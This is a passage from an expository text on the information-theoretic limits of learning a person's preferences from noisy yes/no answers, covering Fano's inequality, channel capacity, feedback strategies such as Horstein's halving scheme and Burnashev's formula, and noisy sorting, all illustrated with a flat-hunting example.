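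Choosing each question in light of earlier answers can still greatly reduce the number needed when only some questions are allowed. Suppose the woman's maximum rent is one of 1,024 amounts, and the website may ask only whether she would pay more than a given sum. With truthful answers, ten questions are enough if each can depend on the earlier answers. If the website has to fix all the sums in advance, it needs 1,023 questions, because leaving one out would make two neighbouring amounts indistinguishable. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this gap persists when answers are randomly flipped. For $K$ possible positions, the number of questions grows with $\log K$ if they can depend on earlier answers and with $K$ if they are fixed in advance. This is consistent with the capacity limit, because most questions on the fixed list have one answer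 that is much more likely than the other, and so provide much less information than $C$.

### From missing bits to wrong estimates

After $n$ answers, at least $\log_2 M - nC$ bits of uncertainty remain on average. *Fano's inequality* converts these missing bits into a probability of error. Let $\hat\theta$ be the learner's estimate and $\delta$ the probability that it is wrong. Suppose a friend of the flat-hunter has to tell someone her true list, and that person already has the website's estimate. The friend first says whether the estimate is right, which resolves $h(\delta)$ bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, she also has to say which of the other $M-1$ candidates is true, which takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits. Hence

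$$H(\theta \mid \hat\theta) \le h(\delta) + \delta \log_2(M-1).$$

The proof in *Quantum information theory* follows the same two steps. It introduces a variable that equals 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right, and applies the chain rule to it.

The learner computes its estimate from the answers, so by the data processing inequality the estimate leaves at least as much uncertainty as the answers do. Replacing $h(\delta)$ by 1 and $M-1$ by $M$ gives

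$$\log_2 M - nC \le 1 + \delta \log_2 M,$$

and therefore

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 M - 1}{C}.$$

For the flat-hunter, with $p = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the right-hand side is just over 16, so the website needs at least 17 answers. Without the two simplifications, the bound is 18. Both are slightly lower than 19 because the website is allowed to be wrong occasionally. When there are many candidates and $\delta$ is small, the bound is close to $\log_2 M / C$. With only two candidates, the right-hand side of the simplified formula is negative, which makes it useless, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend the original inequality.

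We can also fix the number of answers and ask how often the website must fail. Ten answers at $p = 0.1$ carry at most 5.31 of the 10 bits needed. The other 4.69 bits are missing, so by Fano's inequality the website fails at least 37% of the time. The questionnaire with one question per priority fails 65% of the time. Nothing so far rules out that a different set of ten questions might fail less often.

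### The price of unreliable answers

The table gives $\log_2 M / C$ for the flat-hunter's 10 bits, rounded up. These are minimums, but good questioning strategies come close to them when the list of candidates is long.

| Flip probability $p$ | Edge over chance, $1/2 - p$ | Capacity $C$ in bits | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.531 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 53 |
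| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 85 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0290 | 345 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00723 | 1,384 |

Near $p = 1/2$ the cost follows a simple law. The entropy $h(p)$ has its maximum there, so its slope is zero, and its second derivative is $-4/\ln 2$. To second order,

$$C \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\left(\frac12 - p\right)^2.$$

At $p = 0.4$ this gives 0.0289 bits, almost exactly the true value, and even at $p = 0.25$ it is less than 5% too low. Halving a person's edge over chance therefore quadruples the number of answers needed, as the last three rows show. The square comes from sampling error. Random fluctuations in the share of "yes" answers shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many answers.

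The last row describes a woman who leans slightly towards balconies and picks the flat with the balcony 55% of the time. Each of her choices carries 0.0072 bits about which way she leans, so learning that single bit takes about 138 choices. By the same law, rewording a confusing question so that the flip rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the minimum from 345 answers to 85.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on $p$, so $p$ is worth measuring. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one language model try to work out the main idea of a research paper by asking up to 100 questions of another model, which had the full paper and answered yes, no or unknown. On 795 answers that people had also labelled, the answering model agreed with the human label 94.0% of the time and reversed yes and no only 1.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues contrast this with the 10% noise that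 an earlier study assumed. If reversals were the only errors, each answer could carry 0.913 bits instead of 0.531, and anyone who planned for 10% noise would allow for over 70% more questions than the bound requires.

### Other kinds of answer

Suppose the flat-hunter has no idea how to answer one question in five. If she tosses a coin each time, half of those answers are wrong, so $p = 0.1$ and the capacity is 0.531 bits. If she says "don't know" instead, the website loses one answer in five but the rest are all correct, and the capacity is 0.8 bits. The minimum number of answers falls from 19 to 13. This assumes that she is equally likely to say "don't know" whichever answer is true. If flat-hunters who want a cat say it more often than others do, a "don't know" is evidence that she wants one.

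Allowing a third reply could in principle let each answer carry more than one bit. Gao and colleagues show that $n$ answers from a set of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible ones carry at most $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits, or 1.58 bits per answer for yes, no and unknown. An answer carries that much only if all three replies are equally likely and the hidden idea determines the reply. The models that asked the questions probably got far less from each answer. Most of them made nearly all their progress in the first 30 of the 100 questions, although the limit on total information grew by the same amount with every answer.

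In the symmetric channel that Pallone and colleagues analyse, a user choosing among $m$ alternatives picks her true favourite with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise picks one of the $m$ at random. Her answer is therefore her true favourite with probability $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/m$, and each other alternative with probability $(1-\alpha)/m$. The capacity is $\log_2 m$ minus the entropy of this distribution, and a question reaches it if all $m$ alternatives look equally likely to be her favourite.

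With $\alpha = 0.8$ and two options, this is the case $p = 0.1$. With four options, the answer is the favourite 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The capacity is then $2 - 0.848 = 1.152$ bits, and the minimum number of answers falls from 19 to 9.

The comparison assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same as the list gets longer. It may not, because choosing among four flats is harder than choosing between two, and Pallone and colleagues warn that an option's position in a long list may affect the choice. But $\alpha$ would have to fall a long way, to about 0.54, before a four-option answer carried as little information as a two-option one.

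The capacity depends on how the errors are split between "yes" and "no" answers, as well as on the average error rate. Suppose the flat-hunter never says "yes" to something she doesn't want, but says "no" to one in five of the things she does want. If she wants half the things on the list, 10% of her answers are wrong, as before. But the website can now trust every "yes", and the capacity rises to 0.618 bits.

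Answers are much less informative when tenants hide their cats. At the rates given earlier (20% "yes" from those who want a cat, 2% from the others), an answer carries at most 0.070 bits, so it takes about 15 fresh answers to get one bit.

When error rates are unequal, a question usually reaches capacity only if one true answer is somewhat more likely than the other, and such a question may not exist. Pallone and colleagues give an example in which the learner's beliefs about the user's tastes are symmetric around zero, so the two true answers to any comparison between two alternatives are equally likely. If reaching capacity requires one answer to be twice as likely as the other, no comparison reaches it, and the true minimum number of answers is higher than the bound.

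### Uneven priors, tolerances and continuous objectives

When some objectives are more common than others, the learner starts with less uncertainty, and the entropy $H(\theta)$ replaces $\log_2 M$. The same derivation gives

$$n \ge \frac{H(\theta) - 1 - \delta\log_2 M}{C}.$$

If nine tenants in ten want a quiet street, the entropy is 9.47 bits and the leading-order minimum drops from 19 answers to 18. If all ten priorities were that predictable, the entropy would be 4.69 bits and the minimum would be 9 answers, fewer than one per priority.

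Here $\delta$ is an average over tenants, so a website could keep it low by serving typical tenants well and unusual ones badly. If the website has to work for every tenant, including someone who likes noise, the relevant quantity is $\log_2 M$ again, because the worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the average over equally likely candidates. Fano's inequality doesn't require the objectives to be random. *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) proves a version for one fixed sequence and its estimate, such as the actual priorities of a year's clients and the website's guesses. In this version, frequencies within the sequence replace probabilities.

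Allowing small mistakes lowers the required number of answers in a similar way. Scarlett and Cevher replace $M$ by $M/N$, where $N$ is the largest number of candidates that can be close enough to a single estimate. If the estimated list may have at most one wrong priority, $N = 11$, and the 6.5 bits found earlier require, to leading order, at least 13 answers instead of 19.

The bound extends to continuous objectives through a finite set of test points. Suppose the website must estimate how much weight the woman gives to each of five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every error below 0.05. If each weight is restricted to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ combinations, and any two differ by at least 0.1 in some weight. Only the true combination can then be within 0.05 of the estimate in every weight, so the estimate identifies it. A website that could estimate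 every possible set of weights this well could therefore tell these combinations apart, which requires $\log_2 161{,}051 = 17.3$ bits. At $p = 0.1$, that means at least 33 answers, to leading order.

The largest number of points that fit in the space while staying the required distance apart is its *packing number*, and the logarithm of that number takes the place of $\log_2 M$. For $d$ weights, this logarithm grows roughly as $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance adds about $d$ bits. In the example, that requires another nine or ten answers.

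The bound can be far too low if the test points are so close together that a person answers almost identically for all of them, because each answer then carries much less information than $C$. Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing the points as something of an art, since more points make the task harder but greater distances make the points easier to tell apart. They also give tighter limits on the information per answer, based on how much the distributions of answers differ between points.

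### How badly a learner fails with too few answers

Fano's inequality shows that a learner with too few answers must sometimes fail, but it greatly understates how often. If a woman has 100 independent priorities and gives 50 truthful answers, the inequality implies a failure probability of at least 49%. But 50 yes/no answers can produce only $2^{50}$ different records, and the learner makes one estimate from each. It can therefore correctly identify at most $2^{50}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible objectives, so its chance of success is at most $2^{-50}$.

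Information theorists call a result like Fano's a *weak converse* because it shows only that the failure probability cannot approach zero if the learner needs more bits than the answers can carry. A *strong converse* shows that the failure probability then approaches 1 as the problem grows.

For random flips, a similar count gives a strong converse, even if the questions depend on earlier answers. For a fixed objective and rule for choosing questions, different patterns of flips always produce different records, because the records first differ where the patterns do. So there are $2^n$ possible records, one for each pattern. The learner assigns each record to one candidate, so a candidate gets $2^n/M$ records on average. The average chance of success is then at most the total probability of the $2^n/M$ likeliest patterns, which for $p$ below 1/2 are those with the fewest flips. Dividing the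 records unevenly doesn't help, because the extra records are less likely.

With ten answers, each of the 1,024 candidates gets one record on average. The most likely pattern has no flips and has probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the plain questionnaire was the best possible use of ten answers. With 19 answers, each candidate gets 512 records on average, enough for all 191 patterns with at most two flips and 321 of the 969 patterns with three. These patterns have a total probability of 76%, so a website that stops at this leading-order minimum gets the list wrong more than 23% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes at least 27 answers.

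The capacity reappears when the numbers are large. Nearly all the flip patterns that actually occur have about $pn$ flips, and there are about $2^{nh(p)}$ of them. If $2^n/M$ is far smaller than that, a candidate's share of the records covers almost none of them. This happens exactly when $\log_2 M$ exceeds $n(1-h(p)) = nC$ by a sufficient margin. Wolfowitz's strong converse, which *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels* presents in a form that allows feedback, makes the margin explicit:

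$$\log_2 M < nC + K\sqrt{n},$$

where $K$ depends on the channel and the permitted failure probability but not on $n$. A learner that may fail 90% of the time therefore needs almost as many answers as one that may fail 1% of the time, once the objective is complex enough.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, apply Wolfowitz's theorem to a different kind of questioning. Some methods for explaining an AI model's output hide random parts of its input, such as patches of a photograph, and record how the output changes. Each trial is a question, and the set of parts that matter is the unknown objective. Karakaya and Ercetin state that if the number of bits required per query is above capacity, the probability of failure after $n$ queries is at least

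$$1 - e^{-An}$$

for some positive constant $A$, with any decoding method and even with adaptive queries. Their proof is only a sketch, however. It treats the outputs as independent once the queries are fixed, which does not cover queries that depend on earlier outputs. For yes/no answers the counting argument closes this gap, but their main example has continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, and for that case the sketch is incomplete.

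They also simulated a problem with twelve features, two of which mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. An exhaustive search went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at roughly the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6 bits. Two faster, standard methods needed more queries, so too little information was not the only reason they failed.

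At the other extreme, when the learner may almost never fail, Fano's inequality is again too weak. For a single priority at $p = 0.1$, it never requires more than two answers, however small $\delta$ is. Zhu and colleagues prove that the worst-case failure probability in this situation is at least

$$\tfrac14 e^{-nD}, \qquad D = (1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $D = 1.76$, reaching a failure rate of one in a million takes at least 8 answers, but even a majority vote, the best rule when both answers are equally likely beforehand, needs 23. For searching an ordered list, such as the possible rents, Zhu and colleagues combine both requirements into a lower bound of order $\log K/C + \log(1/\delta)/D$. The first term grows with the number of candidates and the second with the required confidence.

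### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the woman's priorities stay the same throughout. If each of her ten priorities instead has a 1% chance of changing every day, the changes create $10 \times h(0.01) = 0.81$ bits of new uncertainty a day. At $p = 0.1$, the website then needs about 1.5 answers a day just to keep its list up to date, for as long as she is looking. The bound becomes a minimum rate of answers, and below that rate the website's information becomes outdated faster than the website can replace it.

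Suppose the flip rate is either 0.1 or 0.4 and the website doesn't know which. If it must decide in advance how many questions to ask, and succeed in both cases, it has to plan for the less reliable answers. The leading-order minimum is then 345 questions, compared with 19 for a flip rate known to be 0.1. *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Compound Channels with Additive Noise* (2016) proves that seeing earlier outputs does not raise the capacity in problems of this kind, but the website can stop early if the answers turn out to be reliable. Assuming a flip rate of 0.1 is risky, because if the true rate is 0.4, a website that stops after 27 answers has collected less than 0.8 of the 10 bits.

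The minimum of 19 answers assumes that errors are independent, and dependence between errors can lower it. Suppose the questionnaire shows two questions per screen, and one screen in ten, at random, has its buttons swapped, which flips both answers. Each answer is still wrong 10% of the time, but both errors in a pair come from the same random event. A pair can therefore carry $2 - h(0.1) = 1.531$ bits, or 0.766 per answer, and the minimum falls to 14 answers. A learner that treats the errors as independent would miss this reduction.

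Dependence can also make recovery impossible. With persistent errors, repeating the ten questions leaves the website with at most the 5.31 bits from the first round. A shared cause can have a similar effect even when every question is new. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her screen is broken and registers random taps throughout. The website then fails about half the time however many answers it collects, even though an answer carries close to half a bit on average, which would seem to make about 20 answers enough.

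The strong converse fails in this example too, because ten answers already succeed about half the time and the failure probability never approaches 1. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* shows that, in general, a strong converse holds only if the best achievable lower and upper limits on the long-run information per answer are equal. For the screen that may be broken, these limits are 0 bits and 1 bit.

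## Questioning strategies that come close to the bound

Learning the flat-hunter's ten priorities at a flip rate of 0.1 takes at least 19 answers, to leading order. The most obvious way to cope with errors is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the website asks about each priority nine times, for 90 answers in total, each majority is wrong with probability 0.0009, so the whole list is right about 99% of the time.

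### Why repetition costs so much

Ninety answers could carry up to 48 bits, but the list contains only 10 bits. Repeating questions wastes the rest of that capacity on confirming what is already known. Once the woman has said three times that she wants a lift, the probability that she does is 99.9%, and six more answers to the same question add almost nothing.

The website would have to repeat each question more often as the list grew. With 1,000 priorities, nine repetitions of each question would leave at least one mistake 59% of the time. Shannon's coding theorem shows that this increase is avoidable. As Canal (2021) explains in *Feedback Coding for Efficient Interactive Machine Learning*, at any rate below capacity there are codes whose error probability approaches zero as the message gets longer. If the analyst may ask any yes/no question about the list, the number of answers per priority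 can therefore stay fixed at any value above $1/C$, here about 1.9.

Stopping early removes much of the waste. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that repeats a question until one of the two answers is probable enough. With independent flips, the rule stops once one reply leads the other by a set number. A lead of four favours the wrong reply with probability $1/(1+9^4)$, about 0.00015. Reaching that lead takes 5 answers on average, because the correct reply's lead grows by an average of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per answer. The ten priorities then take 50 answers on average, and the whole list is right 99.8% of the time.

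If the woman sometimes says "don't know" but never answers wrongly, the website's best strategy is to repeat each question until she answers it. When she says "don't know" one time in five, this takes 12.5 answers on average, exactly 10 bits divided by the capacity of 0.8, and produces no mistakes. In *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues use this channel to show that feedback can make communication simpler and faster without raising the capacity.

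### Halving the probability

When answers can be wrong, the website does better by asking only questions whose answers it can't yet guess. It keeps a probability for every candidate and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a question that splits the probability in half, so that the candidates with a true answer of "yes" have a total probability of 1/2.
2. Ask it once.
3. Multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by $2(1-p)$, and that of every other candidate by $2p$.

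The two factors come from Bayes' rule. If a candidate agrees with the answer, the website would receive that answer with probability $1-p$ under that candidate and 1/2 overall, so the candidate's probability is multiplied by the ratio, $2(1-p)$. If the candidate disagrees, the factor is $2p$. At $p = 0.1$ the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. No candidate's probability drops to zero, so a false answer does not eliminate the true candidate.

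Suppose the website wants to find the woman's maximum rent among 1,024 equally likely amounts, numbered from the lowest. It first asks whether she would pay more than amount 512, and she says yes. Each of the upper 512 amounts rises from 1/1,024 to 1.8/1,024, and each of the lower ones falls to 0.2/1,024, so the upper half now has 90% of the probability. An ordinary binary search would go on to the middle of the upper half, amount 768. But half of the probability now lies below amount 740, because of the 10% chance that the first answer was wrong, so the website asks about 740 instead. If she says no to this question and the two after it, the probabilities change as follows:

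| Would she pay more than... | Answer | Chance that her limit is in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| amount 512? | yes | 10% |
| amount 740? | no | 18% |
| amount 613? | no | 32% |
| amount 543? | no | 58% |

After the third "no" in a row, the first answer is more likely wrong than right. The website next asks about amount 439, which is in the half that an ordinary search would have abandoned. It has not had to repeat any questions to get there.

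To see how fast this works, follow the probability of the true objective. Each answer multiplies it by $2(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and by $2p$ with probability $p$, so its logarithm changes on average by

$$(1-p)\log_2 2(1-p) + p\log_2 2p = 1 - h(p) = C.$$

At $p = 0.1$, a right answer adds 0.848 bits to the log-probability of the true rent and a wrong one subtracts 2.322, for an average gain of 0.531. The log-probability starts at $\log_2(1/1{,}024) = -10$ and has to rise to nearly 0, which takes about 19 answers at that rate. The strategy uses the full capacity for as long as the splits stay even.

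Horstein proposed this scheme in 1963 for a sender who can see what the receiver gets. The sender reports only whether the message is above or below the median of the receiver's probabilities, so a person can do the same job by answering yes/no questions, without knowing anything about codes. Canal used the method to let people control a swarm of robots through a brain-computer interface. Shayevitz and Feder (2009) proved in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching* that Horstein's scheme reaches capacity, which had been a conjecture for decades.

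Burnashev and Zigangirov published a randomised version in 1974, and Gu and Xu quote a guarantee for it that doesn't depend on the list being long. The expected number of answers is at most

$$\frac{\log_2 M + \log_2(1/\delta) + \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}{C}.$$

For 1,024 rents and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 37.

For the list of ten priorities, the first ten halving questions are easy to choose, because asking about each priority once splits the probability evenly every time, but later ones are less obvious. After those ten, each of the website's recorded answers is 90% likely to be correct, and asking about any one priority again would add only 0.211 bits. The agent could instead read seven of the recorded answers back to his client and ask whether all seven are correct. The chance that they are is $0.9^7 = 0.48$, so the split is almost even and her answer carries 0.530 bits,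 if she is as accurate about seven priorities at once as about one.

### Confirmation and Burnashev's formula

Once a single candidate has more than half of the probability, an even split is impossible. The closest thing to it is to ask whether this candidate is the true one, so the website moves from searching to checking. A formula that Burnashev published in 1976 covers both. For large $M$ and small $\delta$, the smallest achievable expected number of answers is approximately

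$$\frac{\log_2 M}{C} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{C_1}.$$

The new constant $C_1$ measures how well the channel can separate two true responses, $z$ and $z'$:

$$C_1 = \max_{z,z'} \sum_y P(y \mid z)\log_2\frac{P(y \mid z)}{P(y \mid z')}.$$

For random flips, $C_1$ equals $(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.54 bits at $p = 0.1$. Zhu and colleagues' constant $D$ is the same quantity in natural logarithms. A yes/no answer can contribute more than one bit because $C_1$ measures the change in the odds, not the reduction in entropy. At $p = 0.1$, each "yes, that's my list" multiplies the odds in favour of the list by nine, and each "no" divides them by nine.

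With 1,024 candidates and a 1% chance of failure, the first term is 18.8 answers and the second is 2.6. The total is about 21 answers on average, compared with 90 when asking each question nine times for the same reliability. Lowering the failure rate from 1% to one in a million adds only about five answers.

Berlin and colleagues explain the second term through a two-phase scheme by Yamamoto and Itoh. The sender first transmits the message with an ordinary code, and the receiver makes a tentative decision. The sender then signals several times whether the decision is right. If the receiver concludes that it was wrong, both start again. The website could do the same by reading the whole list back a few times and starting over if the woman rejects it. Restarts would be rare, so they hardly affect the average. Berlin and colleagues' proof that no scheme can beat the formula has a similar structure,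 which suggests to them that any scheme whose error falls as fast as possible contains both phases in some form.

The formula is exact only in the limit, and 21 is slightly too low for such a short list. One reason is that the required lead must be a whole number of confirming replies. If the website has to establish one yes/no fact from scratch to 99% confidence, Gu and Xu's stopping rule requires a lead of three and takes up to 3.75 answers on average, rather than the 2.6 the formula gives.

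The second term also assumes that the analyst can ask about a single candidate directly. If he can only ask whether the woman would pay more than some amount, he has to ask about amounts just below and just above her limit to confirm it. Gu and Xu prove that the second term then doubles, which brings the total for the rents to about 24.

The splits do not have to be perfectly even. A scheme by Naghshvar and others divides the candidates into two groups with nearly equal probability. When "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be wrong, it achieves both the capacity and Burnashev's best rate of decline in error. *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) extends this to channels where the two error rates differ. Early guarantees for the scheme on short messages were much weaker than its performance in simulations, but *Finite-Blocklength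 Performance of Sequential Transmission over BSC with Noiseless Feedback* (Yang and Wesel, 2019) closed most of that gap.

### What early stopping and adaptive questions each contribute

Burnashev's 21 answers are an average, and some clients have to give many more. If the website must ask everyone the same number of questions, the counting argument for the strong converse shows that it needs at least 35 to keep failures below 1%, even if it chooses each question based on the earlier answers. So most of the saving comes from being able to stop early, as it can with a client who makes no mistakes. A fixed number of questions has to be large enough for clients who happen to make many mistakes.

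Early stopping also increases the number of answers saved by tolerating some failures. With a fixed number of answers, the strong converse implies that this tolerance saves almost nothing on a complex objective. With a variable number, the saving is proportional to the tolerated failure rate. If a website may fail 10% of its clients, it can pick one client in ten at random, ask her nothing and guess, which reduces the average number of answers by 10%. *Moderate Deviation Asymptotics for Variable-Length Codes with Feedback* (2017) cites a matching result by Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, that the achievable rate rises by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$ when a failure probability of $\delta$ is allowed. Because the saving comes entirely from clients who receive only a guess, the average alone is not enough to judge a strategy.

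If the analyst may ask any yes/no question and the flip rate is constant, he can also approach capacity with questions fixed in advance. Zhou and Hero (2019), in *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, point out that such questions need less computation and no feedback, and that the analyst can ask them all in parallel. He can also ask them in a fixed order and stop early. For short messages, though, Yang and colleagues find that adapting the questions helps as well. At a capacity of half a bit, their guarantees are better than the best earlier guarantee for schemes that use feedback only to decide when to stop.

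Adapting the questions makes the search less private. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which someone looks for a number from 1 to 16 by asking whether it is above 8, 4, 2 and then 3. An eavesdropper who hears only the questions can tell that the number is 3 or 4. A landlord who overheard the letting agent's questions could work out the client's maximum rent in the same way. To prevent this, Sun and Zhou find the rough range with questions fixed in advance, then copy each later question to every other range so that the questions don't reveal which range contains the number. This method loses some accuracy.

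### A misjudged flip rate

The factors $2(1-p)$ and $2p$ require a value for $p$. Suppose the website uses $q$ when the true rate is $p$. If it still chooses questions that look evenly split to it, the logarithm of the true objective's probability changes by an average of

$$(1-p)\log_2 2(1-q) + p\log_2 2q$$

bits per answer. Overestimating the flip rate costs little. With a true rate of 0.1 and an assumed rate of 0.2, the gain is 0.478 bits instead of 0.531.

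Underestimating the error rate is much worse. If the website assumes 0.1 and the true rate is 0.25, the gain drops to 0.056 bits, less than a third of the 0.189 that the channel allows. With the same assumption, the average change is negative once the true rate exceeds about 0.27, so each answer tends to make the true objective look less likely. This happens even though the answers are still right more often than wrong, and a learner with the correct $p$ would eventually find the true objective.

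A website that underestimates $p$ also stops too soon. A lead of three replies is wrong about once in 700 times at $p = 0.1$, but once in 28 times at $p = 0.25$, so if $p$ is uncertain, the website should use a high estimate. Shayevitz and Feder derive the rates that their general scheme can achieve under a wrong channel model, so a misjudged flip rate does not always prevent recovery.

### When no permitted question splits evenly

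Halving also fails if the question it needs isn't available. The analyst can then ask the available question with the largest mutual information, a strategy that Pallone and colleagues call *entropy pursuit*. Although this strategy looks only one question ahead, they prove that in their model no other strategy reduces the entropy further over a fixed number of questions. If the analyst can make up alternatives freely, entropy pursuit achieves the capacity bound under moderate conditions on the noise, and comes within a constant factor of it otherwise. For example, a website that can describe imaginary flats can adjust them until each answer is equally likely, whereas one that shows only real flats has to use the closest comparison on the market.

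Reducing entropy is not always the right goal. Zhou and Hero compare a question about the first binary digit of an unknown number with a question about a much later digit. Both can reduce entropy by the same amount, but only the first narrows down the number's rough size. For rents, "Is it an odd-numbered amount?" removes as much uncertainty as "Is it above 512?" but is useless for finding affordable flats. *Optimal Feedback Communication with Information Maximization and Distortion Minimization* (2026) proposes maximising the total information while keeping the estimation error as small as possible at every step.

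Sorting shows exactly how much a restriction on the questions can increase the number needed. Suppose the website wants to rank $N$ flats and may only ask which of two the woman prefers. There are $N!$ possible orders, so a ranking contains about $N\log_2 N$ bits. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) defines the capacity for this task as the largest ratio of $N\log_2 N$ to the average number of comparisons that can be achieved with the probability of any mistake approaching zero.

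Wang and colleagues first show that simple repetition has a capacity of zero for sorting. An ordinary sorting method makes about $N\log_2 N$ different comparisons. If the website repeats each one a fixed number of times, at least one of them has an error probability that does not shrink as $N$ grows. Their better method inserts the flats one at a time into a sorted list and uses the Burnashev-Zigangirov method to find each position. At $p = 0.1$ this takes about $3.77\,N\log_2 N$ comparisons on average, or $6.21\,N\log_2 N$ if the number of comparisons is fixed in advance. The bound from the flip channel's capacity is $1.88\,N\log_2 N$.

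Gu and Xu settled the question a year later. The number of comparisons that sorting requires, to leading order, is

$$\left(\frac1C + \frac{1}{C_1}\right) N\log_2 N,$$

or $2.28\,N\log_2 N$ at $p = 0.1$, about a fifth more than capacity alone would suggest. The extra cost comes from flats that are next to each other in the true order. Only a direct comparison can establish which of two neighbours is better. There are $N-1$ such pairs, so the website must settle each one with an error probability below about $1/N$, which takes about $\log_2 N/C_1$ comparisons.

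This explains why each term is necessary on its own, but not why the bound is their sum, since the same comparisons might serve both purposes. To rule that out, Gu and Xu divide the ranking into groups of about $\log_2 N$ consecutive flats. Even a learner that doesn't have to order the flats within a group needs about $N\log_2 N/C$ comparisons between groups. Ordering neighbours within a group takes additional comparisons.

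The method for reaching the bound starts by sorting a random sample of about $N/\log_2 N$ flats, which takes comparatively few questions. It then places each remaining flat between two of the sampled ones by noisy binary search, accepting a few mistakes, and sorts the short lists in between with high confidence. Finally, it repairs the misplacements. Inserting the flats one by one can't match this, because each insertion has to confirm both neighbours with high confidence, which raises the coefficient to 2.67.

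These strategies rely on errors being independent each time a question is repeated. Gu and Xu note that if the website may compare each pair only once, or if the woman always repeats the same answer, no method can recover the exact order of a long list with high probability. They cite a method that can still recover an approximate order for flip rates below 1/16, with every item within a constant multiple of $\log N$ places of its true position.

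### Questions that are hard to answer

A question that splits the possibilities evenly is little use if the person can't answer it. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues studied robots that learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. Suppose a robot believes the user's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the two movements look the same. A choice between 2 and 8 also splits them at 5, and only someone who prefers a speed near 5 would hesitate.

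Volume removal, a popular method at the time, looked for the question that would rule out the most candidates. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, a question that compares two identical movements scores at least as high as any other. Mutual information avoids this problem. It equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid \theta)$, where the first term is large if the robot can't predict the answer and the second is small if the user can answer confidently. For two identical movements, both terms are 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

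The comparison used four simulated tasks with 100 random objectives. Depending on the task, simulated users gave an average of 2.8–3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.1–6.0 with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" reply reduced these averages to 1.1–1.7 with information gain and 2.0–2.8 with volume removal.

In the user study, 15 people worked with a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects, and 12 with a real robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three experiments. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

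The groups were small, and volume removal was a weak baseline. Questions chosen by information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of how people choose.

The agent who reads back seven answers at once faces the same trade-off. Asking the compound question is better than asking about a single priority again only if her error rate on the compound question stays below about 0.24.

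More recent work lets the flip rate depend on how much a question covers. *Adaptive Beam Alignment using Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation with Trained Questioner* (2026) uses such a model for aiming radio beams, and Sun and Zhou include one in their analysis. In one of Sun and Zhou's examples, the flip rate is $0.1 + 0.3q$, where $q$ is the share of the whole range that the question covers. At the start, a question covering half the range has a flip rate of 0.25, and its answer provides 0.189 bits. A question covering only 28% of the range provides 0.255 bits, because the lower flip rate more than makes up for the uneven split.

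Adapting the questions then raises the information per answer, which was impossible when every question had the same flip rate. If the website fixes all its questions in advance, it gets at most 0.255 bits from each, so finding one of 1,024 rents takes at least 40 answers to leading order. Adapting them lets it ask narrower, more reliable questions as it learns more about the rent. Once it has narrowed the rent down to a twentieth of the range, it can ask whether the rent is in one half of that interval and get 0.508 bits.

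In other situations, narrow questions get the unreliable answers. A woman whose limit is €1,000 can easily say whether she would pay €600, but at €995 her answer may be close to a coin toss. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) extends the halving strategy to searches in which the flip rate may approach 1/2 near the target. With a constant flip rate, the error in the estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, $n$. In the extended version it shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an estimate ten times as precise takes more than a hundred times as many answers.

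## False answers from an adversary with a limited budget

The halving strategy assumes that false answers occur at random. But the flat-hunter's future flatmate, who has her phone, chooses which of her truthful answers to falsify, up to $k$ of them. The website therefore needs a method that works whichever answers the flatmate falsifies.

### The Rényi–Ulam game

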